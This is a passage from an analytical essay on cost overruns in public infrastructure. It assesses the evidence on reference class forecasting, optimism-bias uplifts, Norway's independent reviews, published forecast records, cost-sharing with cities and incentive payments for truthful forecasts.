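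The Treasury's sample of larger projects is better evidence for Park. Those projects overran by 37% even when measured from the full business case, a later starting point than Mott MacDonald usually used and closer to Park's. If that figure is right, large projects had not improved much before 2003, and the later starting point explains less of the fall. Mott MacDonald could not tell whether a companion set of Treasury figures excluded inflation, which would matter a lot for projects that took many years to build.

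The two samples also contain different kinds of project. Mott MacDonald's includes hospitals, prisons, the British Library, the Thames Barrier and the Sizewell B nuclear power station, and at most eight road schemes, while Park's is almost entirely roads. Limiting the earlier sample to transport would not make the fall smaller, because its highways overran by 48%. But a major environmental problem on one road strongly influenced the result for the small group of standard schemes, and the Treasury's larger set of transport projects overran by about 22%.

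The average overrun on private finance projects rose from 1% to 9%. Park suggests that private investors had little reason to exaggerate, so the method had little to correct, and warns that the samples contained only 11 and 8 projects. The two figures may also measure different things. The government had no construction budget of its own to exceed on the earlier projects, so Mott MacDonald counted only the extra payments the government made when something went wrong, as a percentage of the contract price. Mott MacDonald reported these payments for buildings and roads, which made up seven of the 11 projects. Park describes a single definition for all the later projects, based on their full cost. The rise is therefore weak evidence that the rule harmed private finance projects, just as the fall from 47% to 4% among conventional projects is weak evidence of how much it helped them.

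### Comparing Britain with the United States

The American comparison avoids several of these problems, because Park measured both countries' projects in the same way and over the same period. But the difference in average overruns against the actual budgets is only 2.4 percentage points, far too small to be statistically significant. The difference grows to 12.4 points when Park replaces the British budgets with hypothetical P70 ones, which are about 10% larger.

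This adjustment is reasonable for judging how well each country hit its own target. It can't show that British projects had smaller overruns in practice, because no British minister approved those larger budgets.

Park reports that the adjusted gap is significant for all projects (p = 0.032) and for conventionally funded ones (p = 0.036), but not at the usual 5% level for roads alone (p = 0.085). The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the two countries did not really differ. The road result looks much weaker because Park seems to have used a different test for it. Calculations from the published averages and standard deviations give the first two p-values with a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in the expected direction, and the road p-value with a two-sided test, which counts gaps in either direction.

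| Adjusted gap between Britain and the United States | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| All projects | 0.032 | 0.064 |
| Conventionally funded projects | 0.036 | 0.071 |
| Roads | 0.043 | 0.085 |

The evidence is moderate in all three cases, though slightly weaker for roads. For readers who think the method could have made forecasts worse, the two-sided column is the relevant one, and none of its results is significant at the 5% level.

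The method also doesn't seem to have made individual forecasts more precise. Park says it gives more stable forecasts, but the British results were more scattered than the American ones. The typical miss, combining the average error with the spread, was about 40 points in Britain and 28 in the United States. Using the recalculated P70 budgets lowers the British figure only to 36. We would expect this because a percentage uplift corrects bias but not scatter. Differences between the projects may also explain the greater scatter, as the British sample is small and one project overran by 176%.

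We can credit the rule with the difference only if we also know that the two countries performed alike before 2003. Park relies on earlier research that found no significant difference between them, but has no earlier American projects measured in the same way as the later ones.

### What happened to the estimates underneath

A budget that includes an uplift can be accurate because promoters estimate better, or because the uplift covers estimates as bad as before. To tell which, we need the overrun against the base estimate, which would also help decide between Flyvbjerg's and Kahneman's views.

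Park doesn't report base estimates but appears to treat the British road budgets as already containing the 15% uplift that Flyvbjerg's 2004 guidance gives for P50. Park's adjustment to P70 raises the budgets by 10.4%, the same increase as moving from a 15% uplift to the guidance's 27% uplift for P70 (1.27/1.15 = 1.104). If the budgets do contain the 15% uplift, a road with a base estimate of £100 million had a budget of £115 million. With the average road overrun of 4.7%, its final cost was about £120.4 million.

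That is an average overrun of 20.4% against the base estimate, the same as the average Flyvbjerg had reported for roads before the rule. The match is partly a coincidence, since the two samples differ. But it suggests that British road promoters neither improved their estimates much nor, as Kahneman's argument would predict, lowered them to offset the uplift. The median road cost about 8% more than its base estimate, compared with 15% in Flyvbjerg's class, so the typical estimate may have improved while the worst projects remained as bad as before.

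The calculation assumes that budgets contained the full 15% uplift, which they may not have. Mott MacDonald gave 3% as the uplift for a standard civil engineering project that had managed its risks well by contract award. If road budgets contained only 3% when construction began, the average overrun against the estimate before uplift would be about 8%. That would mean estimates had improved a good deal, perhaps because more design work had been done by then.

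Not every promoter followed the rule. Park assumes that all 39 British projects used reference class forecasting, but Edinburgh's tram promoter had dropped its optimism uplift by the time it sought final approval. If some of Park's promoters did the same, the results cover projects that were subject to the rule, including some that didn't use the method. A ministry could still use the results to judge what will happen if it introduces such a rule, but they are less useful for deciding between Kahneman and Flyvbjerg.

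Roads are also the easier case because, according to Flyvbjerg, their promoters seldom compete for grants as rail promoters do. Park had only four British projects that weren't roads, too few to analyse separately. Promoters with little to gain from lowering an estimate probably wouldn't have lowered it under either theory, so Park's results can't settle the disagreement about rail.

### Projects missing from the record

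Park's sample contains only finished projects. This could make the rule look better than it was, because some of the worst projects never finish. It could also hide a benefit, because a bad scheme that a ministry rejects after seeing the uplifted estimate never enters the sample.

The cut-off date has a similar effect. Projects had to win approval after 2003 and finish before 2019, which excludes those that took longer than about 15 years and many that started late in the period. Flyvbjerg's *Curbing Optimism Bias and Strategic Misrepresentation in Planning* (2008) lists London's Crossrail among the first projects to use the method, but the line opened in 2022, too late for Park's sample. Long delays usually add to costs, so the slowest projects are likely to have overrun by more than those that finished in time. The cut-off also applies to the American projects, so it distorts the comparison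 between the countries less than the comparison with earlier British projects.

The earlier British record also has gaps. Mott MacDonald dropped 30 of its 80 projects for lack of information, and found that departments often kept disorganised records after a project was complete. It recommended audits at completion, and again one and five years later, to compare results with forecasts. Without such records, a government cannot properly update its uplifts or find out whether they are working.

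Official auditors were less impressed with progress than Park was. Ten years after the rule, the National Audit Office's *Over-optimism in government projects* (2013) called over-optimism "widespread" and attributed it to many causes. Its examples came from the auditors' own past reports on all kinds of government project. They show that the problem survived the rule, but not whether it had become smaller, because the auditors didn't calculate an average overrun.

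### Whether larger budgets get spent

An uplift could also make projects cost more. Flyvbjerg warned of this in 2006, and the construction management scholar Graham Winch, whom Park cites, later made the same argument. A contractor who knows that a road has a £15 million reserve may press harder for extra payments. The road's managers may resist less, and a council may ask for a better junction, all without anyone being dishonest. Mott MacDonald's list of causes of cost growth includes cases where a project expanded because extra funding unexpectedly became available.

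More than half of Park's British projects finished within their budgets. The median project cost about 5% less than its budget, and one spent less than half of its money. If projects simply spent whatever they had, final costs would cluster at or above the budget, so British managers did not automatically use up the uplift. The larger budgets could still have raised costs somewhat. For example, a road that could have cost £105 million might end up costing £109 million because its managers had £115 million to spend.

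The American median is more suspicious because it was exactly zero for all projects, for conventionally funded projects and for roads, which implies that several projects cost exactly what their budgets allowed. Perhaps their managers spent the whole budget, or reported the budget as the final cost. American estimators didn't use reference class forecasting, so if managers did spend the whole budget, the cause was a generous budget rather than the outside view itself.

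Spending the whole reserve can disguise a failure, as in the Danish project that Themsen followed in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*. In January 2009, parliament gave the railway agency Rail Net Denmark 23.6 billion kroner to replace every signalling system on its network, a budget the agency had set using reference class forecasting.

The project went to plan at first. In November 2015, the agency announced that the project had been harder than expected, and soon afterwards the chief executive, the finance chief and the project's director resigned. The agency still promised to deliver on time and within budget. Over the next two years, its new managers announced that they would spend the entire reserve of 4.3 billion kroner, that the project would be at least nine years late and that they would have to reduce its ambitions.

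If the project keeps within its 23.6 billion kroner, though, it will enter a cost database as a success. Its managers will have delivered less than they promised, so the true overrun for the original project will be higher than the recorded figure. An approver who checks only the final cost against the budget can miss this, especially if promoters know that exceeding the budget is the failure people notice.

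Themsen blamed the method, but one project can't refute a probabilistic forecast. Even a perfectly calibrated P80 budget will be too small for one project in five. Replacing all of a country's signals at once also has few precedents. Still, Denmark's experience is a good reason to record scope and opening dates as well as costs.

A reserve makes money unavailable for other projects even if the promoter never spends it. If a government with a fixed budget sets aside £132 million instead of £100 million for each road, it can begin about three roads for every four it could have begun before. That is sensible if the roads need the money, but wasteful if the uplift is too large. Cantarelli and colleagues also report a concern, from the study of the Bujagali dam in Uganda, that asking for extra contingency at the start could frighten off funders.

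### Whether the ministry chooses better projects

Ministries want accurate budgets partly to choose better projects. There is much less evidence on project choice than on overruns, and some of it is unfavourable. Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan (2022), in *Is there a net economic loss from employing reference class forecasting*, found that using the method on the World Bank's 57 dams would have lost more in benefits by rejecting good dams than it saved by stopping bad ones.

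This can happen because an uplift changes the cost estimate but not the benefit forecast. Suppose two dams each have an estimated cost of $100 million and forecast benefits of $125 million. A 40% uplift raises each cost estimate to $140 million, so the bank rejects both. Each dam would indeed have cost $140 million, but the first would have brought benefits of $110 million and the second $175 million. Rejecting them saves $30 million on the first and loses $35 million on the second.

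Jenkins and colleagues found that errors in the forecast value of the dams had much more to do with errors in benefits than in costs. In an earlier analysis, *The Economic Performance of Hydropower Dams Supported by the World Bank Group*, Baurzhan, Jenkins and Olasehinde-Williams (2021) estimated that the dams had earned a real return of 15.4% a year, or 17.3% with environmental benefits included. Projects with returns that high can still be worth building after a large cost overrun.

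In *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects*, Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins (2023) estimate losses of $2.3 billion on dams that turned out badly and gains of $11.3 billion on dams that did better than expected. They argue that some promising dams should go ahead even if nobody has fully measured the risks. The same small group of economists produced all three analyses, which depend on how the group valued electricity and a dam's wider effects. The World Bank also chose these dams without an uplift. If it had announced one, promoters might have raised their benefit forecasts to compensate, and the bank might have approved a different set.

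The British Treasury's rule covers costs, construction time and benefits, but Park notes that the Department for Transport applies reference class forecasting only to costs. In the department's 2020 data, rail projects had a median benefit shortfall of 30%. A line with an estimated cost of £100 million and forecast benefits of £150 million still passes a cost-benefit test after a 40% uplift raises the cost to £140 million. If the line then costs exactly £140 million but its benefits fall 30% short, the benefits are £105 million, which is £35 million less than the cost.

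A ministry that corrects only the costs can therefore reject good dams whose benefits were underestimated and approve bad railways whose benefits were overestimated. It could also use past results to correct the benefit forecasts, but benefits are harder to measure than costs. Mott MacDonald found that some business cases did not indicate the expected benefits, and that most projects had no review afterwards.

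A project can have an accurate budget and still be expensive. *Infrastructure & Risk* (2014) cites a 2010 review by the Treasury and Infrastructure UK, a government advisory body, which found that Britain paid considerably more than other European countries to build and maintain high-speed railways. Britain's only high-speed line at the time predated the uplift rule, so the review can't show whether the rule raised or lowered costs. But past overruns wouldn't reveal that a country's railways had always been expensive, because a reference class of percentage overruns would give an efficient railway and an extravagant one the same uplift if both had usually exceeded their estimates by the same proportion.

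## What independent review and financial stakes add

Kahneman and Flyvbjerg both attach a condition to the outside view when promoters stand to gain from a low figure, as when a city wants to submit £300 million for a metro that will cost £420 million. Kahneman wants independent agencies to carry out the check, and Flyvbjerg wants forecasters to be penalised for gross errors. A ministry can do either, and it can also publish how each forecast turned out.

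- **Independent estimate:** the ministry decides on a reviewer's figure, so the city's low figure no longer wins approval.
- **Published results:** the city can still submit £300 million, but its 40% overrun becomes public when the line opens, perhaps ten years later.
- **Financial stake:** the city can still submit £300 million, but it has to pay part of the extra £120 million.

An independent estimate is the only one of these measures that works before the decision. It is also the only one that corrects sincere optimists, who don't expect an overrun and so have no reason to fear the penalty for one.

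### Norway's outside reviewers

Norway has used independent reviewers for large state projects since 2000, after a government working group found that 8 out of 11 large projects had overrun. *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns* (Odeck, Welde and Volden, 2015) describes the scheme. The Ministry of Finance chooses consultants by competition and bars any who have worked on the project. Before parliament votes on the money, the consultants examine the agency's estimate and produce their own. The rule first covered projects above 500 million kroner (about €60 million), and the threshold rose to 750 million in 2011.

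Parliament usually approves a budget slightly below P85. The agency has to work to a lower P50 target and needs the ministry's consent to exceed it, so it can't simply spend the reserve.

Odeck and colleagues compared large road projects from before and after the rule.

| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 18 | 22 |
| Average result against budget | 13% over | 11% under |
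| Projects over budget | 72% | 27% |
| Standard deviation | 21.5 | 17.2 |

Smaller roads are a useful comparison because nobody reviewed them. Roads estimated at under 50 million kroner overran by about 11% in both periods, which suggests that road building in general hadn't become easier to price. But large roads below the review threshold also seem to have improved. Odeck and colleagues think the scheme influenced how the agency estimated them, though a separate improvement in managing large projects would have produced the same result.

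Some of the fall in overruns may also come from a change in the budgets. The study treats budgets in both periods as P85 figures. But Klakegg (2025), in *State of Norwegian Projects*, says the road agency began using probabilistic estimates in the mid-1990s, so some of the earlier budgets may have contained less contingency.

Odeck and colleagues conclude that the review reduced overruns without making the agency's estimates more accurate, because the average error went from a 13% overrun to an 11% underrun. This understates the improvement, since the typical error, which combines the average error with the spread, fell from about 25 percentage points to 20.

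They also found that the consultants were more accurate than the agency, since final costs averaged 3% below the consultants' figures and 11% below the agency's. But a P85 budget should cover the final cost of about 85% of projects, so closeness to the average cost is the wrong test. Costs exceeded the agency's budgets in 6 of 22 cases, when about 3 would be expected, so those budgets were if anything too small. If the consultants' errors were as widely spread as the agency's, costs would have exceeded the consultants' figures more than 40% of the time, so those figures would have made worse P85 budgets.

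*Evaluation of Probabilistic Project Cost Estimates* (2021) argues that the measure of accuracy should match the kind of estimate. In its sample of 69 Norwegian projects, the P50 estimates were nearly unbiased. The ranges around them were reasonable overall but didn't identify which projects were riskier.

The later results are good, though fewer projects stayed within budget than intended. Klakegg reports that 94 projects cost 4.4% more than their P50 targets on average and 4.8% less than their approved budgets. About 41% came in below the P50 target, close enough to 50% that chance could explain the difference. But only 74% came in below budget, against roughly 85% intended, and chance would rarely produce so large a gap in 94 projects. Part of the gap arose because budgets were set slightly below P85. *Cost and schedule performance in large government projects* (2024), which covers 111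 projects, found that they finished ten months late on average and that only about a third met both their cost and time targets.

The Norwegian reviewers are outsiders, but they largely take an inside view, because they estimate the cost of the uncertainties in the project's own plan. The scheme is therefore better evidence for independent review than for reference-class forecasting. Edinburgh's tram company also simulated its own project's risks, but no outsider set the allowance for them, which proved far too small.

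However, independent review may not be essential. *Governance regimes for large transport infrastructure investment projects* (2019) found that Sweden has no formal external review of this kind, yet the typical Swedish road in Chapman's data finished close to its budget. Before the scheme began, Norway's overruns also seem to have been lower than most countries'.

### Costs that rise before the review

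A review just before the funding vote comes too late to stop a low estimate from getting a project into the planning system years earlier. Welde, Odeck and Saxebol found that Norwegian road costs rose by 30–50% on average in early planning, while overruns during construction were negligible. A road first presented to politicians at 1 billion kroner might reach the reviewers at 1.4 billion and then finish on budget. By the time of the review, the towns along the route expect the road, and the government may already have passed over others that would have looked better than this one at 1.4 billion. *Cost escalations in the front-end of projects* (2017) warns that governments may choose the wrong projects in this way.

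Since 2005, Norway has also required a review before the cabinet chooses which solution to develop. The consultants assess benefits as well as costs and compare different ways of meeting the need. The government rejected or shelved 71 of 128 proposals after this early review, but only 29 of 237 after the later one (Welde, 2025, *In search of success*). Some of the 71 might have failed anyway, and a shelved project can come back. The two reviews together cost less than 0.2% of the project's cost, so they would pay for themselves even if they rarely stopped a bad project.

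Politicians can still commit to projects before consultants review them. In Norwegian cities, national and local governments negotiate packages of roads and railways, such as the Oslo package worth about €10 billion. Each project in a package is still reviewed, but rejecting one could upset the whole agreement. Large projects also still go over budget. Welde lists a life sciences building that is 84% over and a museum that is 41% over.

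### Publishing how forecasts turned out

In 1989, the American federal government published *Urban rail transit projects*, which compared forecasts with results for ten rail projects in nine urban areas. The Transportation Systems Center produced it, and it is known as the Pickrell report after its main author. Transfers Magazine says that the forecasts exceeded ridership by 65% on average, but the figure must mean that ridership fell 65% short of the forecasts, since Miami's subway alone had a forecast more than five times its actual ridership.

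Pickrell's *A Desire Named Streetcar* (1992) examined the forecasts that had led officials in eight cities to choose rail over other options. Construction costs were well above forecast in seven of the eight projects. Pickrell's 1989 report suggests that officials might have chosen differently with more accurate forecasts.

Ridership forecasts have since improved.

| Projects | Average ridership shortfall |
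|---|---|
| Pickrell's ten projects | 65% |
| Fifteen rail projects completed 2008–2011 | 48% |
| Projects forecast before 2000 | 52% |
| Projects forecast since 2000 | 22% |

The last two rows come from *Are public transit investments based on accurate forecasts?* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which used 164 projects. Some of the remaining 22% probably isn't the forecasters' fault, because American transit ridership has fallen unexpectedly since 2012, partly because of ride-hailing services.

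The timing suggests that embarrassment alone achieved little. Ridership on projects finished about twenty years after the Pickrell report was still 48% below forecast on average. The bigger improvement came in forecasts made after 2000, when the government also began to examine the models behind them. From 2003, it gave cities Summit, a program that calculated how much time passengers would save and produced detailed reports on each ridership forecast. These reports exposed errors that had been hard to find in the models. One consultant told Voulgaris that the practices Summit revealed were bad "to the point of being almost criminal or fraudulent".

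Another forecaster described how errors can survive without anyone intending it. When a forecast is disappointingly low, the team searches the model for mistakes, but it may accept a high one as good news. After enough rounds, most of the mistakes that lowered the forecast are gone and those that raised it remain. Publishing the inputs, and not only the final result, lets someone who doesn't want the project look for the remaining mistakes before the line opens.

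In *What Is a Forecast for?* (2020), Voulgaris interviewed 13 professionals who had prepared or evaluated applications for federal money. Their accounts suggested that forecasters had more reason to care about accuracy because their work had become more transparent, mattered more to local decisions, and had less influence on federal funding. The explanation is plausible, but the interviewees were judging their own profession, and all three changes happened over the same decades. *Crystal Balls and Black Boxes* adds that the government came to require comparisons of forecast and actual results for completed projects, and to consider other criteria such as land use. The American record is therefore better evidence for the reforms as a whole than for any one of them.

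### Making the city pay

British proposals would have given local authorities a financial stake in the schemes they promoted by making them pay 10% of the cost, or 25% for light rail, and at least half of any later increase. The share of the increase matters more than the initial contribution. The table shows what a city would pay towards a light rail line that ends up costing £420 million, depending on the estimate it submits.

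| Rule | City submits £420m | City submits £300m |
|---|---|---|
| City pays 25%, ministry pays all increases | £105m | £75m |
| City pays 25% and half of increases | £105m | £135m |
| City pays 25% and all increases | £105m | £195m |

A contribution alone makes the problem worse, because the city saves £30 million by submitting a low estimate. In general, understating the cost costs the city money only if it pays a larger share of increases than of the original budget.

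Paying half of the increase may not be enough to deter low bids when cities compete. Suppose the line is worth £250 million to the city. After paying its share, the city gains £145 million if it wins with an honest estimate and £115 million if it wins with the low one. As in the game of the two cities, an overrun can deter a low bid only if it costs the winner at least half of what an honest win is worth. Here it leaves the winner only £30 million worse off, less than half of £145 million, so both cities would still submit £300 million. If the winner had to pay the whole increase, it would be £90 million worse off, which is enough to make honest bids possible.

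Sharing the increase does more to discourage weak projects. If the line is worth only £100 million to the city, the first rule still gives it a profit of £25 million for understating the cost. Under the British proposal it would lose £35 million, so it has no reason to apply. But this deters only a city that knows the real cost, because a sincerely optimistic city expects to pay £75 million and applies anyway. The deterrent also depends on the mayor caring about a bill that may arrive after the mayor has left office.

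The available evidence on local financial stakes is discouraging, though it concerns ridership rather than cost. *Trust in forecasts?* studied 67 American projects and found no significant relationship between the share paid by federal grants and the accuracy of ridership forecasts. If local money made forecasters more careful, projects with smaller grants should have had better forecasts. A Swedish study described in *Governance regimes for large transport infrastructure investment projects* found that municipal co-funding affected which projects the government chose, while calculated net benefits had little influence. A city's contribution can therefore help get a project with poor returns into the national plan.

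### Private money

Private investors have reason to insist on good forecasts because they lose their own money when a forecast is wrong, but this incentive can fail, as it did with the Channel Tunnel. When Eurotunnel sold shares to the public in 1987, it told investors that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. Flyvbjerg and colleagues put the final cost at double the forecast. The share price more than tripled in the year and a half before the overruns emerged, then fell by two-thirds, and by two-thirds again when the revenue forecasts also proved too high. Shareholders bore the loss, but they hadn't made the forecast and knew much less about the tunnel than the company did.

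Traffic forecasts can be too optimistic even when private money is at stake. Robert Bain (2009) compared forecast and actual traffic on more than 100 privately financed toll roads and found that traffic averaged about 23% below forecast. The roads in Flyvbjerg's traffic data showed no such shortfall. The difference is probably partly because governments award toll roads through bidding, and a company that expects more traffic can offer a better price. This selection effect favours the most optimistic bidder. Lenders and shareholders may also rely on the winning bidder's forecast.

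Companies that spend their own money also have overruns. Oglend, Osmundsen and Lorentzen found that overruns on Norwegian offshore oil projects, which are exempt from the state's review scheme, increased with the size of the investment. Park's sample of British private finance projects was too small to show whether private money helped.

### Paying for a truthful forecast

A ministry can also design a forecaster's pay so that they expect to earn the most by reporting the forecast they believe. Suppose an engineer thinks a metro has a 30% chance of costing £360 million, 30% of £420 million, 25% of £480 million and 15% of £600 million. The ministry wants a P80 budget, the lowest of these costs with at least an 80% chance of being enough. Given the engineer's beliefs, that is £480 million.

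The ministry offers a fixed fee. Once the metro is finished, it deducts 4% of the difference if the cost exceeded the forecast, or 1% if the cost fell short.

| Forecast | Expected deduction for overruns | Expected deduction for underruns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| £300m | £5.76m | £0 | £5.76m |
| £420m | £1.68m | £0.18m | £1.86m |
| £480m | £0.72m | £0.54m | £1.26m |
| £600m | £0 | £1.56m | £1.56m |

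The engineer does best by reporting £480 million, the P80. Raising the forecast by £1 saves 4p if the metro costs more than the forecast and loses 1p if it doesn't, so it is worth doing until the chance of a higher cost falls to one in five. Equal deductions in both directions would produce a P50 forecast, and a P85 would need deductions for underestimates and overestimates in the ratio 17 to 3.

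The rule makes the engineer report what they believe, which can still be wrong. It also gives them a reason to look up how similar metros turned out, a reason a promoter may not have. But it would hardly affect the city, because a city that values the metro at £250 million would accept an extra £4.5 million in expected deductions if a forecast of £300 million won it the grant. The rule suits an engineer who works for the ministry and gains nothing from approval.

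Even then the rule has flaws. If a high forecast leads the ministry to reject the metro, nobody learns what it would have cost and the engineer keeps the whole fee, which creates a small incentive to be pessimistic. The engineer must also have no control over the spending, or they could profit by letting costs rise to the forecast. And the deduction might not come for ten years. There seems to be no published trial of such a rule on large projects.

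### Inside companies

No one seems to have tested these remedies on company investment either, for example by comparing divisions whose forecasts go to an independent reviewer with divisions whose forecasts don't. *Governing Large Projects* (Lovallo, Cristofaro and Flyvbjerg, 2023) proposes a process for managing large ventures and sets out the steps of reference class forecasting as part of it, but doesn't test the process in an experiment.

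Companies could copy some of what governments do. Headquarters could give a factory manager a P50 target and keep the rest of the budget, as the Norwegian ministries do. Headquarters could also have another division estimate the cost, though reviewers inside a company answer to the executives who may want the factory. Publishing results is harder, because companies rarely want competitors to see their failures.

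Payment rules may suit some companies better than ministries. A retailer that opens forty shops a year can compare forecasts with costs within months, and soon has a long enough record to tell whether its forecasters are skilled or lucky. A mining company that opens one mine a decade would wait too long for such a record, so it would do better to pay for a second estimate before it starts work.
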